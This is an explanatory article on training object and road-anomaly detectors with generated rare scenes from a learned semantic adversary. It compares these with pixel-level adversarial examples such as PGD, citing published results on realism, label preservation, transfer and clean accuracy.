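# Training detectors on rare objects and scenes made by a learned adversary, compared with pixel-level adversarial examples

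## What does it mean to train a generator against a detector?

An object detector is a model that finds objects of known classes in an image and gives each one a box and a class, such as "car" or "pedestrian". It learns from photographs on which people have drawn the correct boxes, so it does worse on rare objects, odd poses and unusual scenes that those photographs seldom show. One remedy is to make the missing images with a generator, a second model that produces or edits images, and to reward the generator whenever the detector fails on its output or has low confidence. A generator used this way is a semantic adversary, because it changes what is in the scene, such as an object's appearance, position or visibility, or the whole setting. The better-known pixel-level adversarial example instead adds a perturbation too small for a person to see.

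Rare driving scenes are hard to obtain by collecting more photographs. *Dash2Sim* (2026), a paper on driving simulation, notes that each extra hour of fleet driving yields mostly common scenes, so rare events become increasingly expensive to collect. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, measured this rarity at Waymo, a driverless taxi operator. They ran automatic filters over 6,391,012 miles of driving logs to find things such as construction zones, special vehicles, and animals or furniture on the road. The filters kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers accepted 30% of that, or roughly 0.03% of the total. These situations are hard for the driving system as a whole, but a detector may handle many of them well, so the figure indicates rarity more than detector failure.

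Familiar objects also have rare forms. Wang, Shrivastava and Gupta (2017) observe in *A-Fast-RCNN* that in a parking garage, another car often hides part of a car, but an air conditioner almost never does. COCO, a standard detection dataset, has more than 10,000 examples of cars, and they argue that even a much larger dataset would miss many such combinations. They support this with examples and do not count occlusions, but the claim is hard to doubt.

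### Two tasks on one street

Suppose a street image shows a bicycle lying on its side, half hidden behind a parked van. "Bicycle" is one of the detector's classes, so the correct output is still a box with that label. If the detector misses the bicycle or gives it another label, the image is a hard positive. A generator that makes hard positives may change the bicycle's pose, colour or visibility, but a person looking at the result must still call it a bicycle, a requirement known as label preservation.

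If the object in the lane is an armchair instead, the detector has no class for it and can only ignore it or assign it a wrong class. An anomaly detector, which flags images or regions that do not belong to the normal data or the known classes, should label the armchair's pixels "anomalous". A generated armchair with that label is a synthetic outlier.

The two tasks send opposite training signals. An anomaly detector trained on the fallen bicycle as an outlier learns to reject bicycles. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for road anomalies, defines an anomaly as an object that fits none of the classes in the training data, so a car in a novel colour does not count. The paper acknowledges that this boundary is sometimes unclear, for example when deciding whether a rickshaw is a car. It therefore includes a second test in which detectors only have to find obstacles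 on the road, whether or not they belong to a known class.

### The objective, and how it goes wrong

Let $x$ be a real image with labels $y$, let $f_\theta$ be the detector with parameters $\theta$, and let $L$ be its loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the labels. The generator $g_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, takes the image and some random numbers $z$ and returns a changed image, whose labels are $\tilde y$. The general objective is

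$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,L(f_\theta(x),\,y) + \lambda\, L(f_\theta(g_\phi(x,z)),\,\tilde y)\,\big] \quad \text{subject to } g_\phi(x,z)\in C.$$

The detector lowers its loss on real and generated images together, with $\lambda$ setting the weight of the generated ones. The generator raises the second term, which is the loss on generated images. The set of acceptable images, $C$, depends on the task. For hard positives, $\tilde y = y$ and $C$ contains the images that a person would label as before. For synthetic outliers, $\tilde y$ marks the new region as anomalous and $C$ contains plausible scenes with an object that really belongs to no known class. Training both models in this way is called joint training, and it usually alternates between several detector updates and one generator update.

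Most of the difficulty is in $C$. *TeachAugment* (Suzuki, 2022), which presents a method for altering training images adversarially, explains that without $C$ the generator can raise the loss by blacking out the picture or turning it into noise. No model can find a bicycle in a black image, so the loss is high but the detector learns nothing. In a milder version of the same shortcut, the system built by Wang and colleagues tended to turn objects upside down, so they had to cap rotations at 10 degrees.

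A generator that makes outliers can take the opposite shortcut, because the surest way to raise an anomaly detector's loss is to draw an ordinary car and label it anomalous. Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner (2022) describe this hazard in their survey *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, where they discuss NFlowJS, which trains its generator and detector together. The generated patches are likely to contain parts that resemble known objects, and a strong penalty for confidence on those patches ruins the model's confidence on real known objects. The designers therefore chose a milder penalty.

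Suzuki's own remedy is a second recognition model, the teacher $f_{\hat\theta}$. The generator maximises a difference,

$$L(f_\theta(g_\phi(x))) - L(f_{\hat\theta}(g_\phi(x))),$$

so an image earns a high value only if the model in training fails on it while the teacher still succeeds. A black rectangle defeats both and earns nothing. This is a neat way to avoid hand-set limits, though the teacher only stands in for a person, and any case on which both models fail drops out of the search even when a person would find it easy. Suzuki also had to add a separate penalty for colours that drift away from those of the training data, so the teacher did not take care of realism by itself.

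Limiting the adversary to a fixed menu of safe-looking edits does not guarantee useful training data either. In *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations*, Blaas, Suau and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers, which name one object per picture, using a menu of ordinary operations such as rotation and brightness changes. After every pass through the training data, they tried all the combinations and used the one with the highest average loss. Test accuracy fell by about one percentage point against a standard baseline, while random choices from the same menu raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points. The search picked the two strongest settings 77% of the time, and Blaas and colleagues suspect that it pulled the training data away from real images. The result may not carry over to detectors, but it is a reason not to assume that the hardest example is the most useful one.

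### Where hard examples come from

Random augmentation is the source of training images that takes the least computation. It flips, crops or recolours images without using the detector, and works well when the edits have few settings. Luo, Mobahi and Bengio (2020) note in *Data Augmentation via Structured Adversarial Perturbations* that random sampling becomes ineffective for transformations with many parameters, because the number of combinations grows too fast for random draws to cover. An adversarial method instead calculates one change that raises the loss.

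Hard example mining selects only from real images already in the dataset. Online hard example mining, the version commonly used for detectors, runs the current detector during training and selects the examples with the highest loss. Wang and colleagues compared it with their own method, which generates occlusions and deformations in the detector's internal features. On the 2007 edition of the PASCAL VOC detection benchmark, their method scored 71.4% in mean average precision (the standard score for object detectors; higher is better) and mining scored 69.9%. On the 2012 edition, mining scored 69.8% and their method 69.0%. Combining one detector of each kind gave 71.7%, compared with 71.2% for two detectors trained with mining and 70.2% for two trained adversarially. The margins are small, but they are consistent with the two methods supplying somewhat different examples.

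A generator can produce cases that no photograph in the dataset shows, though with some loss of realism. Wang and colleagues pointed out early on that a generator also learns from images, so it would need training examples of a rare occurrence to draw it realistically. They avoided this problem by not generating pixels at all. A generator trained on a far larger and more varied collection than the detector's own has a better chance of avoiding it, since objects that are rare in driving footage, such as armchairs, may be common elsewhere.

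A targeted generator is one steered by the detector's errors, loss or uncertainty, and it can take two forms. In the first, the adversary is itself a network in training. *Adversarial AutoAugment* (2019) uses this approach for image classification. Its policy network chooses which edits to apply to a batch of images, and the classifier's loss under each choice is the reward. Reinforcement learning (learning from a score by trial and error) then adjusts the policy toward edits that cause higher losses. The method needs reinforcement learning because the gradient, which would otherwise show how to adjust the policy network, can't pass through the edits. Once trained, such an adversary can make a new hard example in a single pass.

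The other form leaves the generator's weights frozen and searches over its input, separately for each image:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \; L(f_\theta(G(z)),\,\tilde y).$$

The search starts from some $z$, then repeatedly generates the image, runs the detector and adjusts $z$ slightly to increase the loss. This is slow because each image needs its own search. But the generator can be pretrained, and because its weights are frozen, its images tend to stay close to ordinary pictures as long as $z$ stays within its usual range. Restarting the search after each detector update also adapts the examples to the detector's changing weaknesses, as joint training does.

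### The generators themselves

In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator turns random numbers into an image, and a discriminator receives both real and generated images and outputs the probability that each is real. The two train in alternation, the discriminator to tell real images from generated ones and the generator to make them indistinguishable. Suzuki compares adversarial augmentation with this procedure and borrows techniques from it to stabilise training. However, a discriminator only estimates whether an image is real, while a detector locates and classifies objects without assessing realism. A semantic adversary can use both, with the discriminator's score to enforce $C$ and the detector's loss as the objective. GAN training is normally done to obtain the generator, whereas the purpose here is to obtain a better detector.

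A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. Training begins with a real image $x_0$ and adds Gaussian noise step by step, according to

$$q(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \mathcal{N}\big(x_t;\ \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\ \beta_t I\big),$$

where $\beta_t$ sets the amount of noise at step $t$. After enough steps only noise remains. A network learns to predict the noise in $x_t$, and to make a new image one starts from pure noise and applies the network backwards through the steps. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Anomaly Detection and Generation with Diffusion Models*, credit these models with steadier training than GANs and with avoiding mode collapse, the failure in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image. For a semantic adversary that would be a serious defect, because the detector would see the same hard case again and again. The step-by-step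 process also gives a detector's loss many points at which to push the image, at the cost of slower generation.

### Three scores

Suppose an anomaly detector scores 100 pixels, of which 4 belong to the armchair and 96 to ordinary street. When the pixels are ranked from most to least anomalous, the armchair pixels are at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 10. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous pixels that the detector flags. If the cut-off is placed just after each armchair pixel in turn, precision is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/10. The average, 0.79, is the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. FPR95 is the share of normal pixels flagged when the cut-off is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. With only four anomalous pixels, that means catching all of them, so the cut-off is rank 10. The detector also flags the 6 normal pixels above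 it, so FPR95 is 6/96, or about 6%.

If the last armchair pixel moves from rank 10 to rank 52, AUPRC drops only to 0.71, but FPR95 jumps to 50%. A detector can therefore do reasonably well on one metric and poorly on the other. AUPRC also depends on how common anomalies are, so values from different datasets aren't directly comparable. In this example, random scores would give an AUPRC of about 0.04, because 4% of the pixels are anomalous.

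Mean average precision, or mAP, applies the same calculation to boxes. If the ranked list consists of boxes that an object detector proposes for "car", in images that contain four cars, the average precision for cars is again 0.79. If the average precision for pedestrians is 0.61, mAP over the two classes is 0.70. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true one sufficiently, and the score depends heavily on how much overlap is required. The best COCO result of Wang and colleagues is 46.2% when an overlap of one half is enough and 27.1% on COCO's own stricter average.

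### Outlier exposure and the benchmarks

Outlier exposure means training an anomaly detector on known outliers in the hope that it will recognise unknown ones. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) add a second term to a classifier's usual loss. The classifier learns to predict the right class for normal images and to spread its probability evenly over all classes for outlier images, so that low confidence signals an anomaly. The training outliers are separate from the anomalies used in the test. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten everyday categories, using a varied collection of web images as outliers cut FPR95 from 34.9% to 9.5% and raised AUPRC from 59.2% to 90.5%.

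The same paper includes early evidence that generated outliers help much less than real ones. In a separate comparison, training a classifier with a GAN that produced images near its decision boundary raised AUPRC from 51.1% to 59.0%, but worsened FPR95 from 32.3% to 37.3%. Fine-tuning that classifier on real, varied outliers raised AUPRC to 88.5%. GANs in 2018 were weak by later standards, so these results are little guide to what a modern generator could do. The paper's result on difficult outliers may stay relevant for longer. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave these outliers more weight, detection improved on the hardest anomalies and worsened slightly on easy ones such as pure noise.

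An outlier in a road scene normally covers only part of the picture, so researchers often paste one in. Bogdoll and colleagues describe JSR-Net, which trains on images with patches of noise or displaced pieces of the same photograph pasted on the road surface and labeled "anomalous". Others use whole outlier images. In Chan and colleagues' tests on real road anomalies, a method that trains for high uncertainty on outlier images reached an AUPRC of 85.5%, compared with 28.0% for plain classifier confidence. Two other methods with access to outlier data reached only 36.8% and 56.4%, so the data alone does not explain the higher score.

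Those figures come from SegmentMeIfYouCan, whose images are all real. Its anomaly track has 100 web photographs with 26 types of object, and anomalies fill 13.83% of the pixels. Its obstacle track has 327 images of things like stuffed toys and tree stumps on the road, and the obstacles fill 0.12% of the pixels. The labels for both tracks are private. In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019), the Lost & Found portion consists of photographs of real obstacles on German streets, and the Static portion contains synthetic anomalies. *Consensus Synergizes with Memory* (2021), which evaluates on Lost & Found, gives the size of its hidden test set as 1,000 images.

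StreetHazards is entirely synthetic. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) introduced it, with street scenes from the driving simulator CARLA and 250 different object models placed in the test images. *Detecting Anomalies in Semantic Segmentation with Prototypes* (2021) reports 5,125 training images and 1,500 test images, with the two sets taken from different simulated towns. StreetHazards has a far greater variety of objects than the real benchmarks, but Chan and colleagues consider such data unrepresentative of what happens on real roads. A detector trained on artificial insertions might also score well on StreetHazards by picking up traces of the insertion, which real photographs do not contain.

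## How does a semantic rare case differ from a pixel-level adversarial example?

Image models can react to patterns that people overlook, and the traces of a pasted object are a mild example. A pixel-level attack looks for such patterns on purpose. The attacker takes a real image $x$ that the model handles correctly and adds a perturbation $\delta$ that raises the model's loss as far as possible within a size limit $\epsilon$:

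$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The L-infinity norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, is the largest change to any single colour value. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a common limit is $\epsilon = 8/255$, or 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The images within the limit form a "ball" of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$, which is shaped like a box because each value can change by up to $\epsilon$ independently of the others.

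### Projected gradient descent

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, describe the standard method, projected gradient descent or PGD, as a series of steps that increase the loss, with a return to the allowed range after each one. In every round, the attacker runs the model on the current image, computes the loss, and then calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each colour value. Training uses nearly the same calculation to adjust the model's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The attacker moves every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss:

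$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t),\,y))\big).$$

The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any value outside its allowed range to the nearest edge of that range. Suppose a pixel value starts at 120 on the 0–255 scale, with a limit of 8 and a step of 2. If the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 122, 124, 126 and 128, and then stays at 128. The attacker is increasing the loss, even though the method is called projected gradient descent.

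Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, repeat an older explanation of why such small changes are enough. Suppose the model's score is close to a weighted sum of the colour values, $s(x) = w^\top x + b$. The attacker raises each value that has a positive weight and lowers each value that has a negative one, so that all the changes push the score the same way:

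$$s(x+\delta) - s(x) = \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|.$$

A colour image of 416 by 416 pixels has 519,168 values. If the weights have a mean absolute size of 0.001, changing one typical value by 8/255 shifts the score by about 0.00003. Changing every value by that amount, each in the direction that lowers the score, reduces it by $8/255 \times 519{,}168 \times 0.001$, or about 16.3. A score of +10 for "car" would drop to about −6, although no pixel has visibly changed.

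Random noise of the same strength shifts the score far less, because most of its effects cancel out. If all the weights in the example have the same size, noise with random signs typically shifts the score by about 0.02, some 700 times less than the attack does. Ordinary camera noise is therefore very unlikely to produce a pixel-level adversarial example. Real detectors are not linear, which is why PGD recalculates the gradient at every step.

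### When a person replaces the bound

Song and colleagues define both kinds of example formally. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of images that look realistic to people, let $o(x)$ be the label a person would give, and let $\mathcal{T}$ be a set of labelled test images. The person is called an oracle, since the definition treats their label as the truth. For a classifier $f$, the perturbation-based examples are

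$$\mathcal{A}_p = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid \exists x' \in \mathcal{T}:\ \|x-x'\| \le \epsilon,\ f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \ne f(x)\},$$

and the unrestricted examples are

$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid o(x) \ne f(x)\}.$$

A perturbation-based example is close to a test image that the classifier labels correctly and has the same true label, but the classifier mislabels it. An unrestricted example is any realistic image that the classifier mislabels. Every perturbation-based example also meets this condition, so the set of perturbation-based examples, $\mathcal{A}_p$, is a subset of the set of unrestricted examples, $\mathcal{A}_u$.

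The wider definition does not require an attacker. An ordinary photograph of a fallen bicycle belongs to $\mathcal{A}_u$ if the classifier mislabels it, so hard positives are unrestricted adversarial examples whether they are generated or photographed. Synthetic outliers fall outside both definitions because the oracle must choose one of the known labels.

When a norm bound keeps the perturbation small enough, the changed image keeps the original's label and nobody needs to check it. A semantic change has no such bound, so a person or a second model has to check that the label still holds.

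Song and colleagues measured how often generated images lose their intended label. They used a GAN that takes a class label along with random numbers, and searched for inputs whose images fooled a digit classifier. An auxiliary classifier still had to recognise the intended digit, much like the teacher in Suzuki's method. Five workers then labelled each image, with an option for "not a legitimate digit", and the majority decided. The majority vote matched the known label for 99.6% of ordinary digits from the MNIST dataset, but matched the intended label for only 88.8% of generated digits that fooled one of the classifiers. Among the generated digits, the rate was 96.3% for eights but only 57.3% for ones. Training on these images without checking them would therefore teach the model wrong labels, especially for ones.

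That classifier had a mathematical certificate guaranteeing that perturbations of up to 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) could cause errors on at most 5.8% of the training images. The guarantee still held after the attack because it covers only perturbations of existing images, and these digits were new.

Better generators make it easier to preserve labels. Poursaeed and colleagues used StyleGAN, a later GAN that separates broad features, such as viewpoint and furniture, from fine random detail. They adjusted its internal settings until a classifier failed. Workers' majority votes matched the intended label for 99.7% of images with changes to fine detail and 98.7% of those with broader changes. The images showed rooms, cars and cats, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for digits, but a training set can probably tolerate an error rate near 1%.

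The norm bound keeps an altered image realistic only when the bound is small. Song and colleagues raised the limit for PGD to 0.31 so that PGD would fool another certified classifier about as often as their own method did. People then picked out the PGD-altered digits 92.9% of the time and the generated digits 76.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

| | Pixel-level adversarial example | Semantic rare case |
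|---|---|---|
| Search space | Every colour value of one image | Settings of a generator or simulator, such as colour, pose or layout |
| Constraint | No value changes by more than $\epsilon$ | The scene stays plausible and the object keeps its class |
| Who vouches for the label | The norm bound, for free | A person, or a model in a person's place |
| Chance of occurring without an attacker | Close to zero | Varies from common to almost zero |
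| Transfer between models | Usually partial | Also partial, but higher in several direct comparisons |
| What training on them buys | Resistance to small perturbations, often at some cost in clean accuracy | Resistance to similar edits, with small gains or losses in clean accuracy |

### Colour shifts, attribute edits and patches

Many attacks fall between an invisible perturbation and a new scene. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) group them by whether they alter an object's surface imperceptibly, in one local patch, or all over. A visible change, such as a patch, need not be a semantic one. The attacker optimises the colours inside a small area, and the result often looks like a square of coloured noise. People still recognise the scene around it, so the label stays correct, but such squares do not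 appear on real streets by accident.

Colour shifts are closer to the semantic end. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) converted photographs to greyscale and recoloured them with a pretrained network, adjusting its colour hints until a classifier failed. To keep the results natural, they left alone regions where the network predicted the colour with high confidence, such as grey roads, and changed things that come in many colours, such as umbrellas. Without those safeguards the results could look odd. In one image with a blue road, the classifier labelled the scene "tench", a fish, although the car on the road was still clearly visible. A second version of the attack borrows texture from another photograph.

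The colour and texture attacks both transferred better than older attacks. Images made to fool one common classifier also fooled two others 25% to 35% of the time, compared with 11% to 17% for two pixel-level attacks. But the new attacks change the image much more, so the improvement cannot be attributed to colour or texture alone. Transfer was also limited for Song and colleagues' digits. After workers had confirmed the labels, images made against one classifier fooled five others 5% to 23% of the time.

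Attribute edits change one nameable property, such as hair colour or a pair of glasses. *SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) used them mainly against face verification, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. An editing network produced a second version of a face with one attribute changed, and the attack blended the two versions until the system matched the face to someone else's. Across four verification models, blended faces made to fool one model also fooled another in 2% to 24% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 8% for a pixel-level attack. The blended faces had the higher rate for every pair of models.

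Changing the attribute alone almost never worked, though. When the attack could only adjust a single control between the original attribute and the new one, it succeeded in 0.08% of cases against one of the models, so a person who dyed their hair would probably not fool the system. Success rose to 100% when the attack could mix the two versions separately at every point of the editing network's internal features. The second search has thousands of adjustable settings instead of one, so it looks rather like a pixel-level attack in a different set of coordinates. This matters for training data because a generator with that many settings can find failures that depend on fine detail and seldom occur in ordinary photographs, even when the edit is named after a familiar attribute.

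Qiu and colleagues also tried the method on street scenes, with a model that labels every pixel. After they inserted a car next to a pedestrian, the model no longer marked the pedestrian, who was still in view. They show examples but give no success rate.

### Three attacks on the same streets

*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. The paper attacks MapTR, a model that takes images from six cameras on a car and draws a map of the lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings. MapTR is related to object detectors, but it outputs lines instead of boxes, each with a class and confidence score. The attackers tried to remove road boundaries from the map and, separately, to add false ones. They tested each goal on 100 scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset.

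MIRAGE, the paper's own method, searches the internal representation of a diffusion model that generates street scenes. It starts from the encoding of the real photograph and stays near it, and the true road layout guides the generation, so the road should not change. The search can also favour a described change, such as shadows or a wet surface. The two comparison attacks were PGD on the pixels, with a limit of 0.1, and an optimised patch at the roadside. All three attacks used MapTR's gradients.

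| Attack | Boundaries removed | Share of these restored by a median filter | Change in boundaries when trying to add some | Images judged realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel PGD | 72.0% | 80.7% | −20% | 28–52% |
| Roadside patch | 19.2% | 86.5% | −1% | 0–9% |
| MIRAGE | 57.7% | 35.7% | +21% | 80–84% |

PGD was the best at removing boundaries, but a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, undid most of the damage. Such a filter usually removes fine noise but leaves broad shadows in place. Only MIRAGE could add false boundaries, which need a coherent line across the road. A scene generator can draw such a line, but PGD evidently could not. Cleaning MIRAGE's images with a diffusion model removed 78% of the false boundaries but restored only a third of the missing ones.

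The realism scores need some caution. The PGD limit of 0.1 is about 25 steps out of 255, three times the usual 8, so the PGD images were often visibly noisy, and a weaker attack would have looked better. The judges were two vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and they agreed on individual images only slightly more often than chance. Wang, Song and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the large majority of "yes" answers in some categories, and they rely only on the ranking of the three attacks, which was the same for both judges.

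MIRAGE may succeed partly by using its generator to exploit the same sensitivity to faint patterns as PGD, rather than by making semantic changes. In a small test on three scenes, its tightest setting still removed 45.5% of the boundaries, even though the image-quality score there corresponds to a typical difference of about 2 steps out of 255, which a person would hardly notice.

There is better evidence that similar failures happen without an attacker. MapTR missed at least one boundary or divider in 97.5% of 6,008 unmodified samples, though most of these misses were minor. Wang, Song and colleagues then picked 150 of the worst samples and ran a simple route planner on the resulting maps. In two of the three groups of failures, the planned route left the road in 24% and 28% of cases, compared with 52% under MIRAGE's removal attack. Because these samples were chosen for being bad, the figures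 don't measure how often the problem arises in normal driving. They do show that natural images can cause the same kind of error, which would be hard to argue for PGD noise.

### What training on them does to clean accuracy

Adversarial training attacks a model's inputs during training and teaches the model to give the altered inputs their original labels. It works well against the kind of change used in training, and much less well against others. Song and colleagues attacked a PGD-trained digit classifier. The best published perturbation attack succeeded 10.4% of the time, while their generated digits succeeded 85.2% of the time. In Qiu and colleagues' test, an adversarially trained model kept 46.7% accuracy against PGD but only 10% against SemanticAdv.

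An older criticism of adversarial training with small perturbations is that it lowers clean accuracy (accuracy on unmodified images). Poursaeed and colleagues repeat this criticism and attribute the loss to perturbed images following a different distribution from real ones, but they don't measure the loss themselves. In Song and colleagues' results, one digit classifier had 99.5% clean accuracy with normal training and 98.4% with PGD training, while another, of a different design, went from 99.3% to 99.4%. MNIST is too easy to show whether adversarial training generally lowers clean accuracy, but it evidently doesn't always do so.

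*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie and colleagues, 2020), which Poursaeed and colleagues cite, is a better-known counterexample. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale internal signals using their average and spread over a batch of images. Xie and colleagues gave adversarial images a separate set of these layers, so that their statistics did not mix with those of clean images. If that change is enough to turn a loss of accuracy into a gain, part of the usual loss comes from how the two kinds of image share a network, and less of it from the perturbations themselves.

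Poursaeed and colleagues report higher accuracy on unedited images without changing the network. They trained on their StyleGAN edits and, for a model that labels every pixel, on edits from a second generator that fills in a given layout. Accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.5% on rooms and other scenes, from 95.7% to 96.2% on faces, and from 67.9% to 69.3% on the pixel-labelling task. Accuracy on edited images improved far more, for example from 0% to 78.4% on scenes.

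The fact that the examples are unrestricted does not explain the gain. When Poursaeed and colleagues trained on unrestricted examples made by Song and colleagues' method, clean accuracy fell by 1.1 to 1.4 points on three datasets. They attribute the difference to realism, because their own images are closer to real photographs. They also discarded any image that took more than ten steps to fool the classifier, because such images tended to look unnatural. Wrong labels may also have contributed, since many of Song and colleagues' images of the digit 1 no longer looked like a 1.

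The gains are small, and the comparison is only with the original model. A model trained on the same number of StyleGAN images made without an attack might also have improved, because it too would have had more data. Poursaeed and colleagues showed that their edits could make an object detector draw wrong boxes, but they retrained only the classifiers and the pixel-labelling model, so the results don't show whether this training helps detectors.

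The case for pixel-level training may be weaker for detectors than for classifiers. Fang and colleagues, reviewing earlier attacks in 2026, note that detectors generally withstand tiny pixel changes better. They argue that modern detectors also need to cope with plausible changes in appearance, such as paint, wear and decals, which a norm bound of 8/255 does not cover.

### Robustness over scenes instead of pixels

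Seshia, Jha and Dreossi set out a research programme in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, arguing that engineers should specify robustness to changes that have a meaning in the application. For a self-driving car, these are changes to the three-dimensional scene, such as where the other vehicles are and what they look like. One of their reasons is that resources are limited. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million values with 256 possible levels each, and nearly all the combinations are images that no camera will ever record.

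They also point out that many errors do no harm. Their example is an automatic braking system that must keep a car more than 2 metres from any obstacle. They analyse the system twice, first assuming that its image classifier is always right and then assuming that it is always wrong. The classifier's answer decides the outcome in situations that are safe in the first analysis but unsafe in the second, so the search for failures can concentrate on those. One such search varied the position of a car and the brightness of the image. The classifier misclassified a distant car, which did not matter, and a nearby car slightly on the wrong side of the road, which might have led to a crash.

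Results from training on such failures are mixed. Seshia and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which adding counterexamples improved a detector's accuracy by around 10%. In a driving simulator, they retrained a network to recognise a cow on the road, using images it had misclassified. The car still hit the cow in the difficult configurations, but at a lower speed, because the network recognised it sooner and the car braked earlier.

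Seshia and colleagues also tried changing the loss function so that it penalised mainly confident errors. Accuracy on the previously misclassified images rose from 11% to 89%, but accuracy on the original test set fell from 69% to 50%. Random guessing between the two possible answers, "cow" and "not cow", would also score 50%, so the network may have learned little beyond a different default answer. They call the result preliminary. One of the next steps they suggest is combining standard attack methods with differentiable renderers, which can pass gradients from the detector's loss back to the settings of a scene.

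Proponents of training on semantic rare cases describe this focus as a matter of priorities and accept that arbitrary pixel changes are still worth considering for security. When failures arise by accident, it makes sense to weigh each one by how often it occurs and how much harm it does. But an attacker who can choose the input needs only one failure that works, no matter how rarely it occurs naturally.

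How much the difference matters depends on who controls the image. A stranger can't easily set every colour value in a moving car's camera feed, but anyone who uploads a photograph to an online service can set every value in that photograph. Qiu and colleagues tested two commercial face verification services with images made against a different model. At the more lenient threshold on one of the services, their semantic attack, SemanticAdv, succeeded 67.7% of the time and the best pixel-level attack 56.1%. Such a service needs protection against both, and a specification that covers only semantic changes would leave out pixel-level attacks.

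## How can a network learn to hide, move or insert objects?

Adversaries that train alongside a detector have become able to make more kinds of edits over time. A-Fast-RCNN (Wang, Shrivastava and Gupta, 2017) could hide or rotate parts of an object's features. A 2019 system could choose where to paste an object in a photograph, and JTGD (2025) paints cracks and potholes onto clean roads. The two older systems are now mainly of historical interest, but their designers ran into most of the problems that JTGD still has.

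### Hiding and rotating features

A-Fast-RCNN extends Fast R-CNN, a detector that starts from a list of boxes that might contain an object. Fast R-CNN runs its convolutional layers once over the whole image. It then resizes the features inside each box to a small grid of fixed size, a step called region-of-interest (RoI) pooling. Its last layers use each grid to predict a class and a corrected box. With AlexNet, an early image network, the grid has 6 by 6 cells, and each cell holds 256 numbers describing one part of the box.

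The occlusion network receives the grid of a box that contains an object and scores each cell by how much hiding it would hurt the detector. The system then sets all 256 numbers in the chosen cells to zero. If those cells cover the wheels of a car, the detector has to recognise the car from its other parts. For a grid $X$ with true class $c$, the adversary $A$ minimises

$$L_A = -L_{\text{cls}}(F(A(X)),\,c),$$

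where $F$ is the rest of the detector and $L_{\text{cls}}$ its classification loss. The formula has no term for box position, so the adversary gains only by making the class wrong.

Each cell must be either hidden or visible, but the network outputs scores between 0 and 1. To get a mask, the system takes the 18 highest-scoring of the 36 cells and hides 6 of them at random. This sampling blocks the gradient, because a tiny change in one score usually leaves the mask unchanged.

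Wang, Shrivastava and Gupta worked around this by turning the problem into ordinary supervised learning. Before joint training, they slid a window of 2 by 2 cells over each grid, measured the loss at every position, and trained the occlusion network to predict the position with the highest loss. During joint training, the system samples masks from the current scores and uses those that sharply lower the detector's confidence in the right class as new training targets. The idea comes from REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes random choices more likely after they have led to a higher reward.

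The deformation network can train directly on the detector's loss with the sign reversed, without such a workaround, because gradients pass through its edit. It rotates the grid with a spatial transformer, a module that computes each output cell as a weighted average of nearby input cells, and this average changes smoothly with the angle. The network splits the 256 numbers per cell into four groups and rotates each group by its own angle, up to the 10-degree cap. The edit is only a rough approximation of a change of pose, because no physical object deforms with some of its features turning one way and the rest another.

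Working on features also takes little compute, because the system can alter every object in an image separately without running the convolutional layers again. But it produces no picture, so nobody can check whether a person would still recognise the object, and another detector can't reuse the examples. Whether the labels stay correct depends entirely on the limits on mask size and angle.

### How much the learned masks add

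With VGG16, a larger network than AlexNet, the plain detector scored 69.1% mAP on VOC 2007. Adding the deformation network raised this to 69.9%, adding the occlusion network instead raised it to 71.0%, and using both gave 71.4%, a gain of 2.3 points. On VOC 2012 the gain was 2.6 points, from 66.4% to 69.0%. Hard example mining scored about as well overall. Combining detectors of both kinds helped a little, possibly because hard example mining can also pick difficult background boxes, while the adversary alters only boxes that contain an object.

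In an ablation of the occlusion method with AlexNet on VOC 2007, the baseline scored 57.0%. Hiding random cells gave 57.3%, and searching for the worst window at every step gave 57.7%. An occlusion network that was frozen after its initial training gave 57.5%, and one that kept training with the detector gave 58.5%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the occlusion network adapting as the detector changes, although some of these differences are small enough to be chance.

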